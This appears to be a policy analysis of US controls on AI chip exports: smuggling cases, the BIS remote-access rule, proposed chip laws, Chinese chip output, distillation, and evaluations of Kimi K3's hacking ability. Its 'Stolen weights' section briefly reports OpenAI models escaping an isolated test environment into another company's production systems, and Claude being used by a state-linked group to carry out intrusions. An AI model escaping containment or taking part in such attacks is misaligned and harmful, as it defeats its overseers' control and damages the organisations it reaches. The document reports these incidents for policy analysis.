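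Megaspeed had no customers at the time and had never run a data centre. It ended 2023 with $33 million in assets and $5.7 million in cash. The cash would have bought about 25 servers at the average price in the Thai order. Yet Alibaba committed to become its anchor customer, and Megaspeed obtained billions of dollars in financing, which it spent on AI chips. Its suppliers shipped the chips without a licence because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

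None of those steps is a crime in itself. A new cloud company may well sign up a large customer, possibly a Chinese one, before it owns any chips. Whether anyone broke the law depends on where Megaspeed's real headquarters were, whether it sent chips into China, and what its suppliers knew.

One of its primary suppliers was Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur. Inspur is a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. Export controls apply when goods leave the United States or move within or between other countries, so an American company can sell chips to a Chinese-owned firm inside the United States without a licence. McGuire, writing in December 2026, treats this as an open loophole.

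The Commerce and Justice Departments had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, as Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. In February 2025 Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases. In May the American investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal do-not-sell list. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from Nvidia's other customers, possibly including Aivres. The list covered only Nvidia's own sales, and most Nvidia chips reach users through server makers.

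### What Jensen Huang said under oath

Huang gave Nvidia's account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Until then, the company had maintained that it had found no evidence of diversion to China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Huang as now believing that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. He denied lying and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

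Huang said Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. He testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after visits to its data centres, because "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He said the leakage probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", which a chipmaker can hardly control. He acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation) and said he had never given her confidential information. According to Oreskovic, the affair continued after Nvidia had blacklisted her company.

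The defence about distant customers is reasonable for most of Nvidia's sales but weaker for Megaspeed, which was certified under Nvidia's own partner programme. McGuire considers the affair a massive compliance failure whether or not anyone at Nvidia knew of any diversion, and he thinks it shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. He also thinks the hearing failed at its main task, because Huang would not or could not say how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

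Five days later, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is a fugitive. Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for. Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. They also say one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

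Of these claims, Nvidia's decision to stop selling, the investigations and Huang's testimony are on the public record, while the ownership change and the thin finances come from newspaper reporting. No court has tested the allegation that Megaspeed's chips went to China, and Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, who are all individuals. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) notes that the indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Huang, and that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

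### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025. An older CNAS estimate, for 2024 alone, has a median of 140,000 chips and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The ranges are wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers have to infer the total from evidence such as court cases, trade records and the stock that dealers offer for sale.

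The court papers allow a rough check. The Thai order averaged about $227,000 per server. If the servers in the Super Micro case cost the same and held eight chips each, the $510 million worth that allegedly went to China in a few weeks was about 2,250 servers, or 18,000 chips. The full $2.5 billion would be about 88,000 chips. Newer servers cost more, so the real count is probably lower. But newer chips are also more powerful, so each one counts for more in Epoch's figures, which are in H100 equivalents.

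On those assumptions, a single alleged scheme could account for up to an eighth of Epoch's median of 660,000, and three or four of that size would reach the bottom of its range, so the lower end looks quite plausible. The upper end depends on schemes that nobody has caught, and prosecutions are a poor guide to how many of those exist.

These estimates also leave out the chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. Nobody has to smuggle those.

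### The rule on rented compute

When a company rents chips abroad, only data, code and the finished weights cross the border. Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

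*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and stricter licensing. The rule also tightens the duties of chip factories towards their customers.

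This shifts the checking from suppliers to BIS. In 2023 Megaspeed's suppliers could treat it as a Singapore company based on its paperwork. A supplier today would have to apply to BIS, and officials could ask how a firm with $5.7 million in cash was ordering billions of dollars' worth of chips. A front company could still set up in a sixth country, and BIS would then have to notice and add that country to the list.

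Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter reports the transactions. Microsoft can therefore import chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The exemption is sensible if the aim is to keep chips out of China, since a large American company is unlikely to be a front for a Chinese buyer. It also favours a few American companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

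The rule regulates renting by controlling the delivery of chips. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will give companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned). BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for a Chinese company that wants to own the same chips.

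Under the export regulations, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly likely, and officials can infer knowledge when somebody has deliberately avoided the facts. A supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also requires thorough checks on a customer's direct and indirect Chinese ownership. But a supplier that asks properly and receives convincing lies probably lacks knowledge in this sense and has committed no offence.

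If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that owner or operator played no part in the original purchase. Morrison Foerster adds that suppliers cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content. Data centres that were already renting at this scale must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

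BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next, because it judges that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it is hard to police because the same chips can train a language model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, works on both recommender systems and language models. An operator that rents chips to such a company has to know what the customer is running on them, but cloud providers often do not know and sometimes promise not to look.

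### What the limit allows

At 15,824 TPP each, about 758 H100s fit under the limit. How much a company could do with that many chips can be worked out from their speed:

- 758 chips × 989 trillion operations per second ≈ 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at full speed.
- Large training runs typically achieve something like 40 per cent of full speed, which leaves about 3.0 × 10^17.
- Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) that comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

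California's law on frontier developers starts to apply at 10^26 training operations. One site at the limit would need more than ten years to perform that many, and about 43 such sites would have to work together to finish in 90 days. The rule therefore keeps any single unlicensed rental far below the scale of a frontier training run.

This limit is less of an obstacle to training a merely good model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on its H800s. At that rate, 758 chips would finish in about five months. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough compute, without anyone applying for a licence, to repeat the run that startled officials in Washington in early 2025.

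BIS counts linked data centres as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could split a frontier-scale cluster among 43 buildings of 700 chips each, connect them by fibre and rent them all to one customer. Each building would comply on its own, so the rules would not prevent the arrangement.

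The provision does not cover sites that have no connection with one another. This gap matters less for training a single model, because the chips have to exchange results throughout the run, and connecting the sites would make them look very much like linked ones. But a company can answer users' questions or run hundreds of small experiments at separate sites that never communicate. The rule therefore restricts training a frontier model much more than using a finished one, and that difference will become more important as AI companies devote more of their compute to running models. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be among the main subjects of industry comments, which BIS accepts until 19 January 2027.

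### More inspectors

The simplest remedy is to give BIS more staff. In 2025 it had a single export control officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. Under the new rule, BIS has to process licence applications from five more countries, trace ownership through what may be several layers of holding companies, and judge which data centres are linked.

The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote this rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen before. It may mean only that the White House was in a hurry, but BIS still has to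 interpret the rule for exporters and enforce it without having written it.

Even at half a million dollars each, 500 new inspectors would cost $250 million a year, about half the value of the servers that one group allegedly diverted in a few weeks. Cost is therefore a weak argument against hiring them. A better objection is that inspectors can be fooled. The warehouse of replicas was meant to fool them, and more visits of the same kind would not have helped much there. Inspectors need a way to confirm that a particular chip is present and working, and Congress is considering one.

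### Location checks under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms for reliably verifying whether the chips have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms and gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

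The method supporters mostly have in mind uses the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply that no other device can forge. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, and the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A replica server would fail the test because it has no working chip to sign the reply.

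A slow reply proves much less, since ordinary network delays can cause one, and a chip without an internet connection does not reply at all. An enforcement agency would have to treat a long period without replies as a reason to visit. That would still be much better than choosing warehouses with no information, and it would let a small staff concentrate on suspicious cases. Nvidia already has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate the company had deployed to help detect smuggling. A legal requirement would extend such checks to other chipmakers and give the government a claim to the results.

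Nvidia argued in 2025 that building backdoors or kill switches into its chips would give hackers a weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. The objection has some merit against remote disabling. A location check is more modest because it reports where a chip is and leaves it running. But foreign customers may doubt this distinction, and Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in the H20. If such doubts led customers in third countries to buy Chinese chips instead, the United States would lose both the sales and the information that location checks would provide.

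Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. It lists periodic on-site audits as one acceptable mechanism, so the department could choose audits and skip location checks. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, so Rehman wants inspections at random or at very short notice, like those nuclear inspectors carry out. The bill also allows up to a year, which is a long time in this market, though officials could act sooner and choose the stronger method.

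A more basic limit is that the check establishes only where a chip is, not who uses it or who owns the company that holds it. It would help against resale into China, but it would not detect a front company that keeps its chips at their declared location in Malaysia and serves a Chinese customer from there.

Like the AI Overwatch Act, it is part of the defence bill. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. The negotiators may have changed the wording since March.

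### A law on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit legal power to control the remote use of chips as well as their movement. Without that power, BIS has regulated the delivery of chips to data centres and treated a later change of use as a transfer. This arrangement is somewhat fragile. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable", and a company facing penalties would have good reason to contest them. The rule is also limited to data centres overseas, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips were never exported.

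A serious argument for leaving rental alone is that the operator of a rented chip can keep records and cut the customer off, whereas a smuggled chip is permanently outside such control. If Washington closes the rental market, some of the demand will move to smugglers and some to Chinese chipmakers, and American officials will know less than before. The argument is weaker for training, because the customer keeps the model's weights after the run ends and the operator cannot take them back by cutting off access. This supports strict limits on renting chips for large training runs and somewhat lighter limits on renting them to serve users, which the operator can stop at any time.

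A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, as the news agency IANS (2026) reported in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*. Reporting would be voluntary, so it would depend on companies informing on their paying customers. The bill could still be useful where a provider suspects misuse but fears being sued for reporting it.

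The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. AIAIAI.FYI lists three chip measures in the defence bill, and neither this act nor the Cloud Security Act is among them. Any bill that both chambers have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

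## Ways to gain capability without buying controlled chips

Even if the chip controls were perfectly enforced, Chinese developers could still gain capability by using chips made in China, training on the answers of American models, downloading published weights, stealing unpublished ones, or getting more out of the hardware they already have. These routes differ greatly in how much they add. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces a few per cent of what Nvidia does, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by almost two-thirds each year. All of these routes weaken the limit on China, and published weights also make capability less concentrated in a few companies.

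### Chips made in China

Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), is its main manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027. The Council deliberately assumed very high production, 2 million chips in 2026, to show that even this would not close the gap, so the match between the two estimates is partly coincidental. Huawei's own plan was smaller. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives a 2026 target of up to 1.6 million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits), including those already in stock. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so this would be enough for about 800,000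 of them.

Chinese chip production matters even at a few per cent of Nvidia's output, because China has so few advanced chips to start with. CNAS's comparison with the H200 allowance implies that Chinese factories would make fewer than 425,000 H100 equivalents in 2026. That could increase the stock that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025 by up to two-fifths.

Memory is currently the main limit on production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and the United States has restricted sales of it to China since December 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of under 4 per cent already includes stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM and slower substitutes. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026)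 reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping memory of its own without naming the source.

The shortage shows in prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the price of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 per cent above quotes from two months earlier. Huawei rates the chip at roughly half the speed of an H200, which sells for more than $25,000. The older 910C had sold out by August, and Liang judged in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. Buyers are presumably paying more for a slower chip because they can't get enough of the faster one, though pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips may be part of the reason.

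Lithography, the step that projects circuit patterns onto silicon, limits chip quality. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it has never been able to sell one to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes some layers several times, which keeps it at the 7-nanometre generation that TSMC reached in 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites JP Morgan's estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for a similar process. SMIC also gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does.

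Wafer supply is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A wafer holds roughly 80 dies of the 910 series' size. If only a quarter of them worked, making 1.6 million usable dies would take 80,000 wafers, or about six weeks of that capacity, though phone chips compete for the same production lines. Epoch AI expects that if memory becomes plentiful towards 2030, the weaker performance of each chip will become the main constraint, with Huawei still three to four years behind Nvidia.

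### Orders placed through front companies

Much of China's "domestic" AI chip production came from Taiwan. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Those dies are enough for 1.45 million two-die chips. SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's total shipments for 2024 and 2025 at about 1.3 million, so the stockpile could in principle have covered all of them. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to use up the TSMC dies within nine months.

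Foundries are easier to deceive than one might expect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. The customer can also order a modest die and have another company package several of them into a product above the legal limit. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance threshold.

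BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip made on a process of 16/14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip, and get a licence to ship it, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets set criteria for being "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
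- A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms the same thing.

The test relies on facts that are hard to fake. A foundry knows which process it is running, and whoever packages the dies can determine how many transistors the finished product has, so neither has to rely on the customer's claims about the chip's speed.

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, foundries could not tell whether they still had to make these checks. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to confirm that they did. He was concerned about sales of unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China, the kind of export that had supplied Huawei.

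The November 2026 rule keeps the presumption and removes some of the exceptions. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article for the South Korean newspaper ETNews, that a designer can no longer rely on a transistor count and must qualify through BIS instead if it or its ultimate parent is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or one of the country groups of concern, which include China and Russia. The change targets Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that split a large design into dies small enough to pass. It also removes a quick route to production for honest small designers in those five countries, and South Korean packaging companies, which hold six of the 24 places on the approved list, fear losing their business.

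A front company in Taiwan that hides its Chinese owner well enough could still qualify as an authorised designer. Under the original rule, a company headquartered in Taiwan or a close American ally qualified before BIS had examined it individually, provided it had no parent in China and agreed to report certain information. That arrangement was due to end in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended it to 31 December, after which a designer that has applied for approval can keep the status for 180 days.

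### Chipmaking machines and the MATCH Act

The foundry rules keep China from ordering chips abroad, and equipment controls are meant to keep it from making good ones at home. Existing rules restrict the most advanced machines, but Chinese factories can still import many DUV machines. A bill to change that, the MATCH Act, reached the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

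Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original version of the MATCH Act included a ban on DUV lithography exports to all of China, restrictions on five named Chinese companies, and a 150-day deadline for allies to adopt equivalent controls, after which Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to their machines. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) also calls for allies to refuse licences for servicing equipment at listed factories. Lithography machines need spare parts and specialist engineers throughout their lives, so a servicing ban would gradually wear down the machines China already has, which a sales ban alone would leave running.

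The version in the annual defence bill is weaker. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) quote Chris McGuire as saying that negotiators softened it but that it would still forbid the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The same bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says controls written into law are almost impossible to change. That would also make mistakes harder to correct.

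Allied governments have reason to resist controls on chipmaking equipment, because ASML and its Japanese competitors would lose sales in one of their largest markets and Chinese toolmakers would gain those customers. The case for equipment controls is still stronger than the case for chip controls, because China's chipmakers can replace an Nvidia chip with a worse one of their own, but nobody in China makes a good substitute for ASML's better DUV machines. The effect would be slow, since SMIC has already bought a lot of equipment, and it would fall mainly on the factories China plans for the late 2020s.

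### Training on another model's answers

Distillation needs no controlled hardware beyond what ordinary training uses. The developer of the weaker model, the student, sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and keeps the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to produce those answers word by word. Training minimises −Σ log p(wₜ | question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the teacher's word at position t and p is the probability the student gives it. A developer that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to every other possible word, which contain much more information. A customer using an API usually gets only the text, and American developers now hide or summarise most of their models' step-by-step reasoning.

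In January 2025, DeepSeek published a good measurement of how much capability a model can gain from training on a stronger model's output. It took an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights and trained it on 800,000 examples prepared with its own much larger model, R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. The same Alibaba model reached only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. This was a favourable case because DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, and mathematical answers are easy to check, so it could discard the bad examples.

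American developers say Chinese competitors do this to them on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told members of Congress the same month that DeepSeek was disguising its access to OpenAI's models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a broader accusation against Chinese companies in April, and the Chinese embassy rejected it. DeepSeek had answered an earlier charge from OpenAI in 2025, saying it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers but that the web pages in its training data contained some.

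Anthropic's numbers don't support the idea that these companies simply copied American models. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (word fragments), 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Distillation at this scale can improve an existing model, especially in coding and reasoning, but someone still has to pay for the main training run. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its own small student models, but MiniMax's 13 million could have made a real difference.

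A model's safeguards may also limit what a student model can learn from it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's latest model was so much weaker at hacking than its American competitors. The reason may be that the public versions of American models often refuse to write attack code, so their answers contain little of that skill to copy. Moonshot may equally have put less effort into hacking, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

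### Published weights and the test of Kimi K3

Woodward and Rogoyski note that American companies such as Meta led at first in publishing model weights, but Chinese companies lead now. Publication therefore now mostly spreads Chinese capability to the rest of the world and does little to bring American capability to China. It also gives companies and governments elsewhere an alternative to a few American suppliers.

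Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, is the best-tested recent example. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which Moonshot later published under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Stored at one byte per weight, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so a user needs about 20 of them just to load the model, which in practice means three servers. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but a university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group easily could.

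*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests by the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation of how well K3 could attack computers. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarises a *South China Morning Post* story.

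| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June 2026) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | about 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The gap in exploit development is clear, because zero successes in 41 tries make a true success rate above about 9 per cent unlikely, while the American models averaged nearly 50 per cent. The network result is less precise, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less from them than the table shows. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting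 attacks.

The single complete attack still deserves attention because many systems are small and poorly defended. The result applies only to those, since the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave K3 its first foothold. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which the best public models completed just over half of a realistic simulated attack and none finished it. If the two exercises are comparable, K3 reached roughly the same level in July as the best public models had around the start of the year, a lag of about half a year.

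The supply of new open-weight models depends on a few companies. Moonshot or Alibaba could stop publishing them for commercial reasons, or because the Chinese government told them to. Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models would still have the old ones, but would fall behind as those became outdated.

### Stolen weights

No leading American developer is publicly known to have lost a frontier model's weights to a foreign state. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. The publicly known cases are different. In 2023, the weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the open internet about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers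 while he was working with Chinese companies. The stolen files were not model weights, but an employee who can copy such files can sometimes copy weights too.

AI is also reducing the human work needed for break-ins. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude in 2025 to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment it believed to be isolated and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the escape mainly as a failure of containment. Containing a model is a different task from keeping out spies, but both depend on the same control of credentials and network connections.

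In 2024, the research institute RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. The highest level should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach it and that doing so would take years. Anthropic designed its stronger protections of May 2025 to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and explicitly excluded the most sophisticated state programmes. Developers have probably improved their security since, but they have published little that would let outsiders check.

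Developers have a useful defence against the theft of model weights: because the files are so large, capping traffic from the machines that hold them makes copying slow. A model as large as K3 would take about six hours to leave a data centre over a connection of one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take 26 days, and staff would have a good chance of noticing. The cap doesn't stop an insider who can change it or carry out a disk.

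A stolen model still needs chips to run. An intelligence service that wanted a capable hacking tool would need only a few servers, so chip controls provide almost no protection against that use. Serving a hundred million people or training the model further takes far more hardware, so the controls still have some effect on those uses.

### Better algorithms and the length of a delay

Developers also learn to do more with the same chips, through better training data, better model designs and less wasted computation. The length of the delay that a hardware gap buys depends on how fast this happens. Let G be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, g the factor by which the follower's compute grows each year, and e the yearly gain in efficiency. (This e has nothing to do with the mathematical constant.)

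- The leader trains a model today with compute C. The follower has C/G.
- After t years the follower has C/G × gᵗ, and each unit of it does the work of eᵗ units today.
- The follower can match today's model once C/G × (e × g)ᵗ = C, so t = ln G / ln(e × g).

With a tenfold compute gap, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and no growth in the follower's hardware, the delay is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If the follower's compute also doubles every year, the delay falls to ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years.

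Woodward and Rogoyski cite a halving time of eight months, which corresponds to e = 2.8. The national compute shares of 72 and 10 per cent make G about 7. China's total growth in compute is hard to estimate, but the upper estimate for domestic chips alone gives a g of roughly 1.4, and smuggled and rented chips would raise it.

| Compute gap (G), with e = 2.8 | No growth (g = 1) | g = 1.4 | g = 2 | g = 3 |
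|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 years | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 1.9 years | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.2 years | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The 1.4-year delay in the central case is a rough estimate. The eight-month figure comes from models built between 2012 and 2023 and ranges from about 5 to 14 months. If G and g stay the same, that range gives a delay of 1.0 to 2.1 years.

The formula also assumes that every improvement reaches the follower immediately. American developers have become more secretive about their methods, which lowers e for everybody else. e also depends on compute, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Both effects would make the real delay longer than the table shows.

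Yet the observed lag is shorter. K3 was perhaps half a year behind in hacking, where it did badly, and Chinese models in general trail by months. At the same rates, a six-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of only about a factor of two. One likely reason is that G should compare single training runs rather than national totals. American compute serves an enormous number of users and several competing developers, while a Chinese company can put a large share of its compute into one model. Distillation and smuggled chips shorten the lag further. Public tests may also make the lag look shorter than it is, since developers can train for them.

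The follower can reach a fixed level of capability without closing the gap, because the leader's compute grows too. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of l each year, the gap after t years is G × (l/g)ᵗ. Efficiency does not appear in this expression because it helps both sides equally. If American compute keeps tripling each year and Chinese compute grows by a factor of 1.4, a sevenfold gap becomes fifteenfold after one year. By the time the follower matches today's best model, the leader has about 20 times the follower's compute. If both grew threefold each year, the gap would stay at seven and the follower would reach each new level about 11 months late, indefinitely.

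Whether the relative gap or the absolute level of capability matters depends on the danger. In a military or commercial rivalry the relative gap matters, and controls that slow the follower's growth can widen it for years. But a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous no matter how much better the leader's newest model is. Against that danger, chip controls give at most a year or two to build defences, and less if a developer publishes the weights of a model that has reached that level.

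## Export controls on AI models

Chip controls apply before a model is trained. Governments can also restrict finished models, and the United States has tried this twice. In January 2025 it issued a rule on the weights of the most advanced models but never enforced it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals worldwide from using two models. Officials justified both measures as ways to keep capability from rival states, though the second also cut off allies and, for more than two weeks, Americans.

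### Chips, weights and answers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the AI Diffusion Rule, argues for strict treatment of model weights because anyone who has a weight file can copy it, which nobody can do with a chip. A terrorist group that obtained one copy might keep the model's whole capability permanently, and stopping further copies from spreading would be hard.

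A mistake is much easier to correct with API access, because the developer can close the account. But the developer has to know who its users are, and most online services have never needed to ask their customers' nationality.

| | Chips | Weights | API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foreign user gets | A physical object | A file | Answers |
| Can the user make more? | No | Yes, without limit | No, though distillation transfers some capability |
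| After a breach | The user keeps that chip's computing power | Nobody can recall the model | The developer can cut the user off |
| Who carries out the control | Exporters, suppliers and customs | The developer and whoever stores the file | The developer |

### Release, deemed exports and is-informed letters

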